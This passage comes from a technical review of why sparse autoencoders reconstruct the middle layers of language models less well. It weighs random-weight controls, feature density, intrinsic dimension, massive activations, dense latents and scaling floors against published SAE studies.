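SAE training could also produce a peak in reconstruction error in the middle of any transformer, whatever the model had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) provide a control for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Every SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with k = 32.

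Some of the random copies had the models' weights from before training. In others, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either in the whole model or everywhere except the embeddings. They also ran the trained models on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

Reconstruction error tended to fall with depth in both the trained models and the copies with random weights, and tended to rise only in the trained models that received noise. Heap and colleagues do not report a peak in the middle layers, but a small one is possible because they describe the profiles in general terms and show the values only in plots. The results from the copies with random weights suggest that TopK training with a fixed k and width tends to make error fall with depth in a random transformer and does not create a large middle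 peak.

The fall in the random models may come from the network itself. In a separate experiment, Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and Pythia's token embeddings through a small random MLP. SAEs then needed less latent activity to explain the same share of the variance. Random layers may therefore make their inputs easier to reconstruct without having learned anything about language.

The similar trend in the trained models could have a different cause. Massive activations lower the total error in the middle layers of trained Pythia models, while untrained copies of Pythia-160M have no dominant direction at any layer. Researchers would need to compare trained and random models using content FVU to separate the two causes.

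The amount of training text is unlikely to explain the profiles. Heap and colleagues used 100 million tokens for the main experiments and got similar results with a billion on two of the models. But cutting the text to one million tokens made the SAEs for Pythia-1B much worse. Halving k or varying the SAE width from 16 to 128 times the size of the residual stream also didn't change the order of the trained and random versions of Pythia-160M.

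This control covers only one model family, and only the smaller models in it have an SAE at every layer. It still makes the training method a less likely explanation for the middle peak in Qwen3-8B, where the SAEs also had the same k and width at every layer.

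## Do middle layers hold more active features at once?

Middle layers probably have more active features per token than early layers, but there is little evidence that they have more than late layers. Language models seem to work out the grammar and meaning of a text by the middle of the network, and the activations there vary in more independent ways. Later layers keep much of that information and add to it. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows a real model's features well enough to count them.

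### The density hypothesis

The density hypothesis is that middle layers are harder to reconstruct because a typical token has more active features there. Early layers mostly represent the current token and late layers mostly represent the next one, but middle layers may represent many abstract properties at once, such as the topic, the grammatical role of a word and who is speaking. If each property needs its own latent, an SAE on a middle layer must use more latents or leave a larger error.

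The same pattern could arise without extra features. If the variance is spread more evenly over the same number of features, as in one of the made-up layers with 60 active components, a small set of latents captures less of it. A high error or a high L0 is therefore not enough to show that a layer has more features active at once.

Superposition is a further reason why dense layers might be difficult. Suppose an encoder reads feature i by taking the dot product of the activation with a probe vector b_i. If each feature j has a direction a_j and a strength z_j, the result is

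reading of feature i = z_i (b_i · a_i) + Σ z_j (b_i · a_j)

where the sum covers the other active features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, express interference as this sum. In a space with d dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d. The overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so k other features of strength 1 add up to roughly √(k/d). In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, that is 0.21 for 100 active features and 0.29 for 200. Doubling the number of active features therefore adds about 40 percent to the noise in every reading, which makes the encoder more likely to miss weak features or activate the wrong latents.

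### How many active features fit into 2,304 dimensions?

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rough scale. If there are n possible features and at most k are active, the number of dimensions that suffices for exact recovery is proportional to

k ln(n/k)

With n = 16,384, the width of the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs, the formula gives about 510 dimensions for k = 100 and 880 for k = 200. Both are well below Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, but the formula leaves out a constant multiplier. If the constant were 3, 100 active features would need about 1,530 dimensions and 200 would need about 2,640, more than the model has. We don't know the constant for a real model's feature directions, so the formula doesn't rule out recovery at either density.

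SAE encoders are also weaker than the recovery method behind this formula. That method finds the combination of features with the smallest total strength among all those that reproduce the activation exactly. An SAE encoder only multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and zeroes the small values.

Garg and colleagues prove that reading features linearly takes a number of dimensions that grows roughly with k², not k. In the worst case, all the interference terms have the same sign. To keep their sum below a tolerance ε, each overlap has to be below about ε/k, and fitting n directions with such small overlaps takes on the order of k² ln n dimensions. They also show that adding an offset and an activation function doesn't significantly increase the number of features a model can store. Their lower bound is proportional to

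(k² / ln k) × ln(n/k)

For n = 16,384, doubling k from 100 to 200 triples this quantity but raises k ln(n/k) by only about 70 percent. A layer with more features active at once could therefore be much harder for an SAE to reconstruct, even if a better decoder could still recover every feature.

This argument is only suggestive for Gemma. The proof covers every possible combination of k features, while FVU is an average over the combinations that occur in text. The lower bound also applies only to very large sets of features. If k is 100 and we tolerate an error of half a feature's maximum strength, the bound applies only to sets of more than 20 million features.

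In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that some SAEs learned many densely active latents when k, the number of latents active per token, was about 256 or more, and especially at 512. With that many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by using much the same directions on every token, as principal component analysis (PCA) does. Most comparisons between layers set k to a far smaller share of the model's dimensions.

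Middle layers don't seem dense enough for sparse dictionaries to lose their advantage over PCA. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs with 64 active latents against PCA with 64 components and an adaptive version of PCA. The SAEs reconstructed the variance outside PC1 better than both versions of PCA, although they still missed 12 to 33 percent of it.

L0 is not a reliable count of active features, because it also depends on which latents the dictionary contains. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues, by analogy to vocabulary, that if a dictionary has one word fewer but can still describe every situation perfectly, some situation must take twice as many words to describe. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, but one that lacks a latent for a common feature may similarly use several others in its place. A layer with many different features across a dataset could then have a high L0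 even if few of them are active on each token.

### Intrinsic dimension rises in the middle of language models

Intrinsic dimension measures the complexity of a set of activations and doesn't require an SAE. It is roughly the number of coordinates needed to specify a point in the set. Points on a curved sheet have an intrinsic dimension of 2, even if the sheet lies in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

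Researchers can estimate it from the distances between neighbouring activations. Let μ be the distance from an activation to its second-nearest neighbour, divided by the distance to its nearest one. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, then

P(μ > x) = x^(−D)

where D is the intrinsic dimension. When D is 10, the second neighbour is typically about 7 percent farther away than the first. When D is 40, it is less than 2 percent farther away.

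In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this method that also uses more distant neighbours. They tested five 32-layer language models, taking the activation at the last token of each 20-token passage. In Llama 3 8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, the main peak started at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak near the end, which was lower than the main peak in every model except OLMo.

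The main peak in intrinsic dimension depends on what the models have learned about language. Untrained models had no peak, and with shuffled text, intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer. The shuffled-text result supports the density hypothesis, since shuffled text has less grammar and meaning to represent.

Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers to recover properties of a sentence from each layer. As intrinsic dimension rose, the classifiers became worse at recovering the sentence's length and words, but they reached their best or nearly best accuracy at detecting wrong word order and words that didn't fit the meaning. This matches the first half of the density hypothesis, in which the model moves from individual tokens to abstract properties.

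The second half has less support. After the peak, accuracy on grammar and meaning mostly stayed high, and information about individual words partly returned. Late layers may therefore represent abstract properties and specific words together, which would make them at least as dense as middle layers. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear classifiers for a multiple-choice science test were most accurate between 25 and 75 percent of the way through several models and got worse after that. Some information may disappear in late layers or become harder for a linear classifier to read.

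The high accuracy of linear classifiers in the middle layers isn't direct evidence that more features are active there either. More active features mean more interference, which should make each feature harder for a linear classifier to detect. High accuracy does mean that the information is present, but it could be even easier to extract from a layer with fewer active features.

Intrinsic dimension is also a poor measure of how many features are active. Its values in these models are on the order of ten, far below the L0 of most SAEs. If 100 features were active but 20 underlying quantities determined all their strengths, the intrinsic dimension would be 20. The estimate could also rise without any new features becoming active, if energy were spread more evenly across the same ones. This is because weak features barely change the distances between neighbours, so they add little to the estimate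 until they become stronger relative to the others.

A layer can have high intrinsic dimension and still be easier to reconstruct than other layers, as in Llama. Layer 16 is well within the high-dimensional phase of Llama 3 8B, and layer 27 is outside it. But in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 was the easiest of the three measured layers to reconstruct and layer 27 was the hardest, with or without PC1.

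### Why another study found a dip

Intrinsic dimension follows a rather different pattern in transformers trained on other kinds of data. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, studied protein models of three sizes. Intrinsic dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers, and rose again at the end. In models trained on images, it peaked early at 25 to 32, then fell to about 22 at roughly 40 percent of the network's depth. The two larger image models had a second, shallower peak later.

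Valeriani and colleagues found the most semantic information in the low-dimensional layers after the first peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues found it during the peak. Cheng and colleagues think differences in method may partly explain the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a sequence, which may remove properties that differ from token to token. They also tested whether neighbouring activations belonged to the same class, instead of training a classifier.

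The results from language models are more relevant to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs the activation of a single token, so results based on activations averaged over a sequence could miss much of what the SAE has to represent.

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that layers with higher intrinsic dimension better predicted people's brain responses to language. This suggests that those layers contain abstract, generally useful information about a text, but it doesn't show how many features carry that information.

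### Entropy falls because of massive activations

Entropy seems to contradict the intrinsic dimension results, because it falls in the middle layers of many language models. It measures how evenly a text's activations are spread over different directions. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, calculate it from the shares p_i of the total squared length that lie along the principal directions:

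S = −Σ p_i ln p_i

The exponential of S can serve as an effective number of directions. It is 50 when 50 directions have equal shares, and close to 1 when one direction has almost all of the total.

In Pythia-410M, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. It stays high throughout BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, and varies less in Mamba, which is not a transformer. Skean and colleagues interpret the drop in Pythia as a bottleneck that filters out information. If they are right, the middle layers should have fewer active features.

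Massive activations explain the drop better. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first token's massive activation from Llama 3 8B, the entropy rose from 0.02 bits to between 0.4 and 0.5 bits. Some models, including Pythia-410M, build up their massive activations in several steps. Removing one step restored only part of the entropy, and removing all of them eliminated the compression.

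One token can greatly reduce the effective number of directions. In the earlier example of a 128-token text, the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. If all the vectors are at right angles, the effective number of directions is 1.1 with the first token and 127 without it.

Intrinsic dimension is much less sensitive to this, because it depends on ratios between local distances. Cheng and colleagues also used only the last token of each passage, so their data excluded the first token's activation. The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Points along a winding curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the curve can pass through many directions and give a high entropy.

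Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still regard the middle layers as a compression phase, in which a few dominant directions preserve high-level context. But the dominant direction comes mainly from the first token, so the low entropy doesn't show that ordinary tokens have few active features.

Even without massive activations, a rise in entropy could come from either more active features or a more equal spread of energy among them. Applied to the energies in the two made-up layers with 60 active components each, the formula gives an effective number of 38 for the uneven layer and 60 for the even one.

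### What a layer adds and what the stream keeps

Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at several points within each layer. The drop was large in the residual stream but usually mild in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, before the model adds them to the stream. Measurements of a block's output, including how many features are active at once, can therefore be misleading about the stream.

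Because the residual stream accumulates these outputs, it can have the most active features several layers after the layer that writes the most. Suppose five successive layers write 5, 10, 15, 10 and 5 new features, and the model removes none of them. The stream then has 5, 15, 30, 40 and 45 active features after each layer, so the number peaks after the fifth layer even though the third writes the most. If the fifth layer also removed more than five features, the peak would come after the fourth.

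Density could plausibly explain why reconstruction error in GPT-2 small peaks in the middle layers for block outputs, including in the TinyStories sweep, but near the end for the residual stream.

There is some evidence that GPT-2 small keeps information about individual tokens through most of its layers. Using an SAE three quarters of the way through the model, Gao and colleagues found that the residual stream seems to have two partly separate subspaces. About a quarter of the SAE's latents lie mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, and each of them responds to a fairly small set of tokens, equivalent to fewer than 100. Some of the other latents respond to up to 1,000, so broader features exist alongside token-specific ones at this depth.

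### Later tokens are harder to reconstruct

Comparing tokens at different positions is a useful second test of density, because the layer and the SAE stay the same and only the amount of preceding text changes. If context gives a token more active features, later tokens should be harder to reconstruct. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that they are. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI hypothesize that this is because the residual stream has more features at later positions.

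Lieberum and colleagues measured the effect in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents. The error was close to zero at the start and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. After that, it depended on what the SAE reconstructed:

- For attention outputs, it was almost flat after 100 tokens.
- For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.
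- For the residual stream, it kept rising and levelled off more gradually.

Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention is most useful for long-range connections, while MLP blocks do more local processing, such as recognizing short phrases. Their explanation fits the density hypothesis, because additional context would then add more to the attention outputs than to the MLP outputs. The residual stream's slower levelling-off also makes sense if the stream accumulates information from both.

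Vector length probably doesn't fully explain why the error rises at later positions, because Gao and colleagues found the same trend after scaling every vector to length one. Longer vectors at later positions could still raise the error in Gemma, where all activations are divided by the same constant. In GPT-2 small, massive activations make the first token unusually easy to reconstruct, but they occur only at that token, so they can't explain why the error continues to rise afterwards.

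A stronger objection is that activations at later positions are more varied. At the first position there is no earlier text, so each token can produce only one activation, and an SAE can learn to reconstruct the common ones very well. Each additional token greatly increases the number of possible contexts, so later activations could be harder to reconstruct even if each had the same number of active features.

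Counting the active latents at each position (L0) would help separate these explanations. In a JumpReLU SAE, more active features should increase both L0 and the error, while greater variety across texts could increase the error alone. A more even spread of energy could also increase both, but it is less clear why more context would even out the energy of existing features without adding new ones. On balance, the position results support more active features over a more even spread, but they don't rule out greater variety.

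The curves also provide little evidence about which layers are densest, because Lieberum and colleagues found qualitatively similar ones in other layers and models. To support the claim about middle layers, the error or L0 would have to rise more with token position in those layers than in early and late ones.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some features, such as those that track a token's position in a sentence, might be active on a large share of tokens. If middle layers had more such features, their SAEs should have more latents that are often active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) counted the latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found no peak in the middle layers.

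| Layers of Gemma 2 2B | Share of latents that are dense |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Rises briefly at some layers |
| 5–23 | Very stable |
| 24–25 | Increases |

The early spikes disappear if a latent counts as dense only when it is active on 20 or 30 percent of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues therefore attribute the spikes to variation in SAE training. The increase in the last two layers is more consistent.

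The plot shows shares rather than counts for each layer, but we can estimate the number of dense latents at the last layer. There, 21 dense latents promote or suppress words that start with a particular letter, and these make up 20 percent of the dense latents, so the total is about 105 out of 16,384 latents. Since each dense latent is active on more than a tenth of tokens, together they contribute at least 10 to L0.

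Dense latents seem to reflect the model's activations rather than a fault in SAE training. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents at the last layer and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned far fewer dense latents. Doing the same with an equally large set of ordinary latents didn't have this effect, and training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents either.

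There are still fewer dense directions than dense latents, because many of the latents form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, with each latent representing one end of the same line. Gao and colleagues found similar pairs in GPT-2 small but suspected an optimization failure, because the less active latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable.

Dense latents differ more across layers in what they represent than in how many there are. Those that track position within a sentence or paragraph are most common before layer 10. In the last layers, many relate to the next token's first letter or to how uncertain the prediction is. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain less than half of dense latents, and some may combine several rarer features.

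The flat profile is evidence against the version of the density hypothesis in which the middle layers have many more features that are almost always active. The middle layers could still have more rare features, which could account for most of L0. But the earlier estimates of a suitable L0 for Gemma 2 2B were similar at layers 5 and 12, which suggests that the number of active features increases at most modestly between them.

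Some dense latents in the middle layers may also make L0 a misleading measure of how much a layer represents. Their meaning seems to depend on the text. In one passage, a pair of latents at layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a second language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs with the strongest effects, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other passages.

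These latents might still represent a general property that is hard to describe. But if the model reuses the same direction for different concepts, a middle layer can represent a wider range of concepts without more active latents on any one token.

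## Is the remaining error something a sparse dictionary cannot express?

A sparse dictionary probably cannot express some of the remaining error, but no study has shown that this part is larger in the middle layers. The closest thing to evidence is that, as dictionaries get wider, the error falls more slowly at the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models than at early or late ones. We would expect this if middle layers had more structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions, but a large number of rare features could have the same effect.

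### Three sources of error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, model an activation x as a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder:

x = Σ w_i y_i + Dense(x)

Each y_i is a feature's direction and w_i is its strength, which is zero on most tokens. Dense(x) is anything that a few directions can't capture, such as random noise. If an SAE has learned only the most common features, its error has three parts:

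error = missing features + introduced error + Dense(x)

Missing features have no latent, so a wider SAE might find them. Introduced error comes from features that have latents, but whose directions or strengths the SAE gets slightly wrong. The dense part is the only one a sparse dictionary can't express.

SAEs can leave a large error even when a sparse dictionary could express the data almost perfectly, so a large error is not enough to show that dense structure exists. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations as sparse sums of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and the right sparsity, explained only about two thirds of the variance and closely matched just three of the directions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the directions.

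### How much of the error is linear

A feature that the SAE misses is still present in the activation, so a linear map can often pick it out. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for the matrix b that best predicts the error vector from x. They fitted it on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which also excludes most massive activations. What remains after adding this prediction to the reconstruction is the nonlinear error:

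nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + bx)

The linear map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error (R², averaged over dimensions). It explained less when the SAE had more latents or a higher L0.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the dictionary got wider at a fixed L0. Nearly all of the improvement came from the linear part of the error, which makes sense if that part contains the missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone, and found that they had smaller, less linearly predictable error than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs. Some of the linear error in Gemma Scope therefore probably consists of features that an SAE could learn.

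For SAEs with an L0 near 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the total error as

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

This gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for a million. The constant makes up 85 percent of the second figure and is also larger than the nonlinear FVU. If both trends continue, even an extremely wide SAE would leave some error that a linear map can predict. Engels and colleagues attribute this linear error to dense structure, and most of the nonlinear error to mistakes that the SAE introduces.

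They tested this interpretation on artificial activations made from an SAE's own output, where the features are known. They added noise to the activations to imitate dense structure, and to the reconstruction to imitate error introduced by the SAE. Their estimates of the two parts correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on sparse sums of random directions, so it may depend on properties of the SAE's output that real activations don't fully share.

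The term "nonlinear error" can also be misleading. The error is x − x̂, and x is a linear function of itself, so any nonlinear part must come from x̂. An SAE that output zero for every token would have no nonlinear error, even though it would reconstruct nothing. A high nonlinear FVU therefore doesn't show that a layer contains structure that a sparse dictionary can't express.

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error differed slightly in other tests. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear error, and their latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Each part increased the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size.

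The results by depth are suggestive but inconclusive. In Gemma 2 2B at layers 5 and 19, and in Gemma 2 9B at layers 9 and 31, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as the dictionary got wider, unlike at the middle layers. Engels and colleagues call this decrease uncertain because Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs at those layers. The result is also about how the nonlinear error changes with width, not how large it is at each layer, which they show only in plots.

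Their only result that covers every layer is how well a linear map predicts the squared length of the error. For SAEs with an L0 near 50, R² is low in the first few layers, between about 0.8 and 0.95 in most of the network, and much lower again in the last few layers. In their model, high predictability means the error consists mostly of missing features that overlap little. By that reasoning, the error in the middle layers should be easier to learn than the error in the first and last few layers. This is some evidence against the idea that middle layers are unusually hard for a sparse dictionary to express, although R² doesn't measure how large the error is.

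### Would a better encoder help?

An ordinary SAE encoder can activate the wrong latents when features overlap. Suppose two latents have directions with a cosine of 0.5, and only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1. An encoder that projects the activation onto each direction gets 1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, so the second latent activates by mistake unless its threshold is above 0.5. An encoder with a second step could subtract the first latent's contribution, which would leave nothing to activate the second.

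*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an encoder of this kind. It starts with no active latents and repeats the following step five times:

new latents = AbsTopK(S × old latents + W(x − b))

AbsTopK keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, and the learned matrix S lets latents correct one another. The paper argues that ordinary encoders are too simple to find good sparse codes, even when the dictionary is fixed. Earlier work on neural networks for sparse coding found the same problem.

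Engels and colleagues measured how much the encoder matters at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower method that picks latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error. They kept the same dictionary and the same number of active latents per token. Total FVU fell by only 3 to 5 percent, and nonlinear FVU hardly changed.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nonlinear error consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes. One possible explanation is that the dictionary's directions are slightly wrong, which no encoder can fix afterwards. Training with a better encoder from the start might produce a better dictionary, so the experiment doesn't rule out larger gains. Engels and colleagues ran the experiment only at this middle layer, so we don't know whether encoder error is larger there than elsewhere.

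### A floor under the scaling curve

Gao and colleagues initially expected the error to approach zero as the dictionary got wider, because an arbitrarily large SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly. But their scaling laws fitted the data much better with a constant added, which they call the irreducible loss. For GPT-4 it depends on k:

irreducible loss = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln k)

The constant is 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.17 at k = 256. For an SAE with 16 million latents and k = 32, the full formula gives an error of 0.30, so the constant accounts for two thirds of it.

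Gao and colleagues don't fully understand where the constant comes from, but they hypothesize that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure, some of which may be pure noise. To see how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small's activations. The error scaled as the number of latents to the power of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for the real activations. Doubling the number of latents therefore reduces the error by about 16 percent on real activations, but by less than 3 percent on noise.

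These two components could produce an apparent floor in the error. For example, suppose that at a width of 16,384, structured components contribute 0.20 to the error and noise contributes 0.10.

| Width | Structured part (exponent −0.26) | Noise-like part (exponent −0.04) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 million | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 67 million | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

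The total falls quickly at first and then levels off, so it appears to approach a constant even though both parts are still shrinking. Shi and colleagues point out about the fit for Gemma 2 9B that a constant extrapolated beyond the measured widths doesn't prove that some error is irreducible.

If middle layers have a larger noise-like part, their error should fall more slowly with width. Gao and colleagues don't report the constant at different depths, and their GPT-4 formula comes from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. But we can calculate a rough exponent at three depths from Delisle and Tan's measurements of SAEs of different widths. The Gemma figures are for an L0 of 70, and the Llama figures are for an L0 of about 30.

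| Model | Widths compared | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16k and 65k | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16k and 131k | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32k and 131k | −0.14 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

In both Gemma 2 models, the error falls most slowly at the middle layer. Using content FVU, which leaves out PC1, gives almost the same exponents, so massive activations don't explain the difference. If the error in Gemma 2 9B were a mixture of two parts, one with the exponent from GPT-2 small and the other with the exponent from Gaussian noise, the noise-like part would be roughly 15 percent of the error at the early layer, 65 percent at the middle layer and 45 percent at the late layer.

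These percentages are only illustrative, because the exponents for Gemma's structured components could be quite different. Many rare features would also make the error fall slowly, and two widths are too few to tell these explanations apart or to fit a constant. That would require comparing SAEs trained to convergence at four or more widths, at several depths of the same model, which none of these studies reports.

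### Features that form curves

Features that vary along a curve are another possible source of error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts such as days of the week, colours, temperatures and years at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for days of the week, for example, form a loop. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests the model uses these curves.

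A curved feature doesn't have to cause reconstruction error. A circle lies in a plane, so four latents, one in each direction along the plane's two axes, can reconstruct every point on it exactly. At most two of them are active at once, so the cost is one extra active latent. If the SAE instead places m latents evenly around the circle and uses one at a time, the FVU is approximately

π² / (3m²)

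The error is about 5 percent with 8 latents and about 1.3 percent with 16, so a wider dictionary keeps reducing it. Shi and colleagues also note that curvature alone doesn't imply a floor on the error.

Surfaces with more dimensions are much harder to cover this way. If only one of m latents is active at a time, the error on a D-dimensional surface falls roughly as m^(−2/D), so with ten dimensions the exponent is only −0.2. Intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle of several language models, which could help explain why wider dictionaries are less effective there. But SAEs use many latents at once, and none of these studies has tested this explanation.

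Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, with dictionaries 8 and 16 times as wide as the residual stream and between 64 and 256 active latents. For each curve, they selected the latents that best reconstructed it, one at a time. Reconstruction kept improving well after they had selected as many latents as the curve's dimensions would require. Most latents covered only part of a curve. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the same final digit in every decade, while others tracked the decade itself.

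The SAEs therefore reconstructed curved features with more latents than necessary. A layer with many curved features could need a higher L0 to reach the same error, and the density hypothesis predicts the same for layers with more active features. The experiment covers only one layer, about 60 percent of the way through the model, so it doesn't show whether this happens more in the middle. It is also poorly suited to explaining large errors, because Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

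### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Much of the activation at a middle layer is information carried forward from earlier layers. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove the part that is linearly predictable before training an SAE. They fit a matrix A and an offset c that predict a later activation from an earlier one, and train the SAE on the difference:

residual = later activation − (A × earlier activation + c)

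To reconstruct the full activation, they add the SAE's output to the linear prediction, which they now calculate from the earlier layer's reconstruction.

The test covered layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents, of which 40 to 320 were active per token. Ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90 percent of the variance in the full activation. The new SAEs explained 78 to 86 percent of it, but only 70 to 83 percent of the variance in the residual, the part that an earlier layer can't predict linearly. The residual is therefore harder to reconstruct than the full activation. This may be partly because the linear map carries massive activations forward, which removes from the residual a direction that SAEs reconstruct easily.

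The new SAEs had larger error but preserved the model's predictions better when each received the original activation. With all four layers replaced and k = 320, the prediction loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing several layers in sequence raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with the new SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. So some of the variance that ordinary SAEs reconstruct seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

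Engels and colleagues also found that the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of Gemma 2 9B predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear error at layer 20. So a small part of the error that looks inexpressible at this layer is information that earlier SAEs had already captured.

Neither experiment compares middle layers with late ones. Poduval and colleagues don't give explained variance for individual layers. Even if they did, the late layers would be missing, because they studied no layers beyond three quarters of the way through Pythia-1.4B or beyond layer 26 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.
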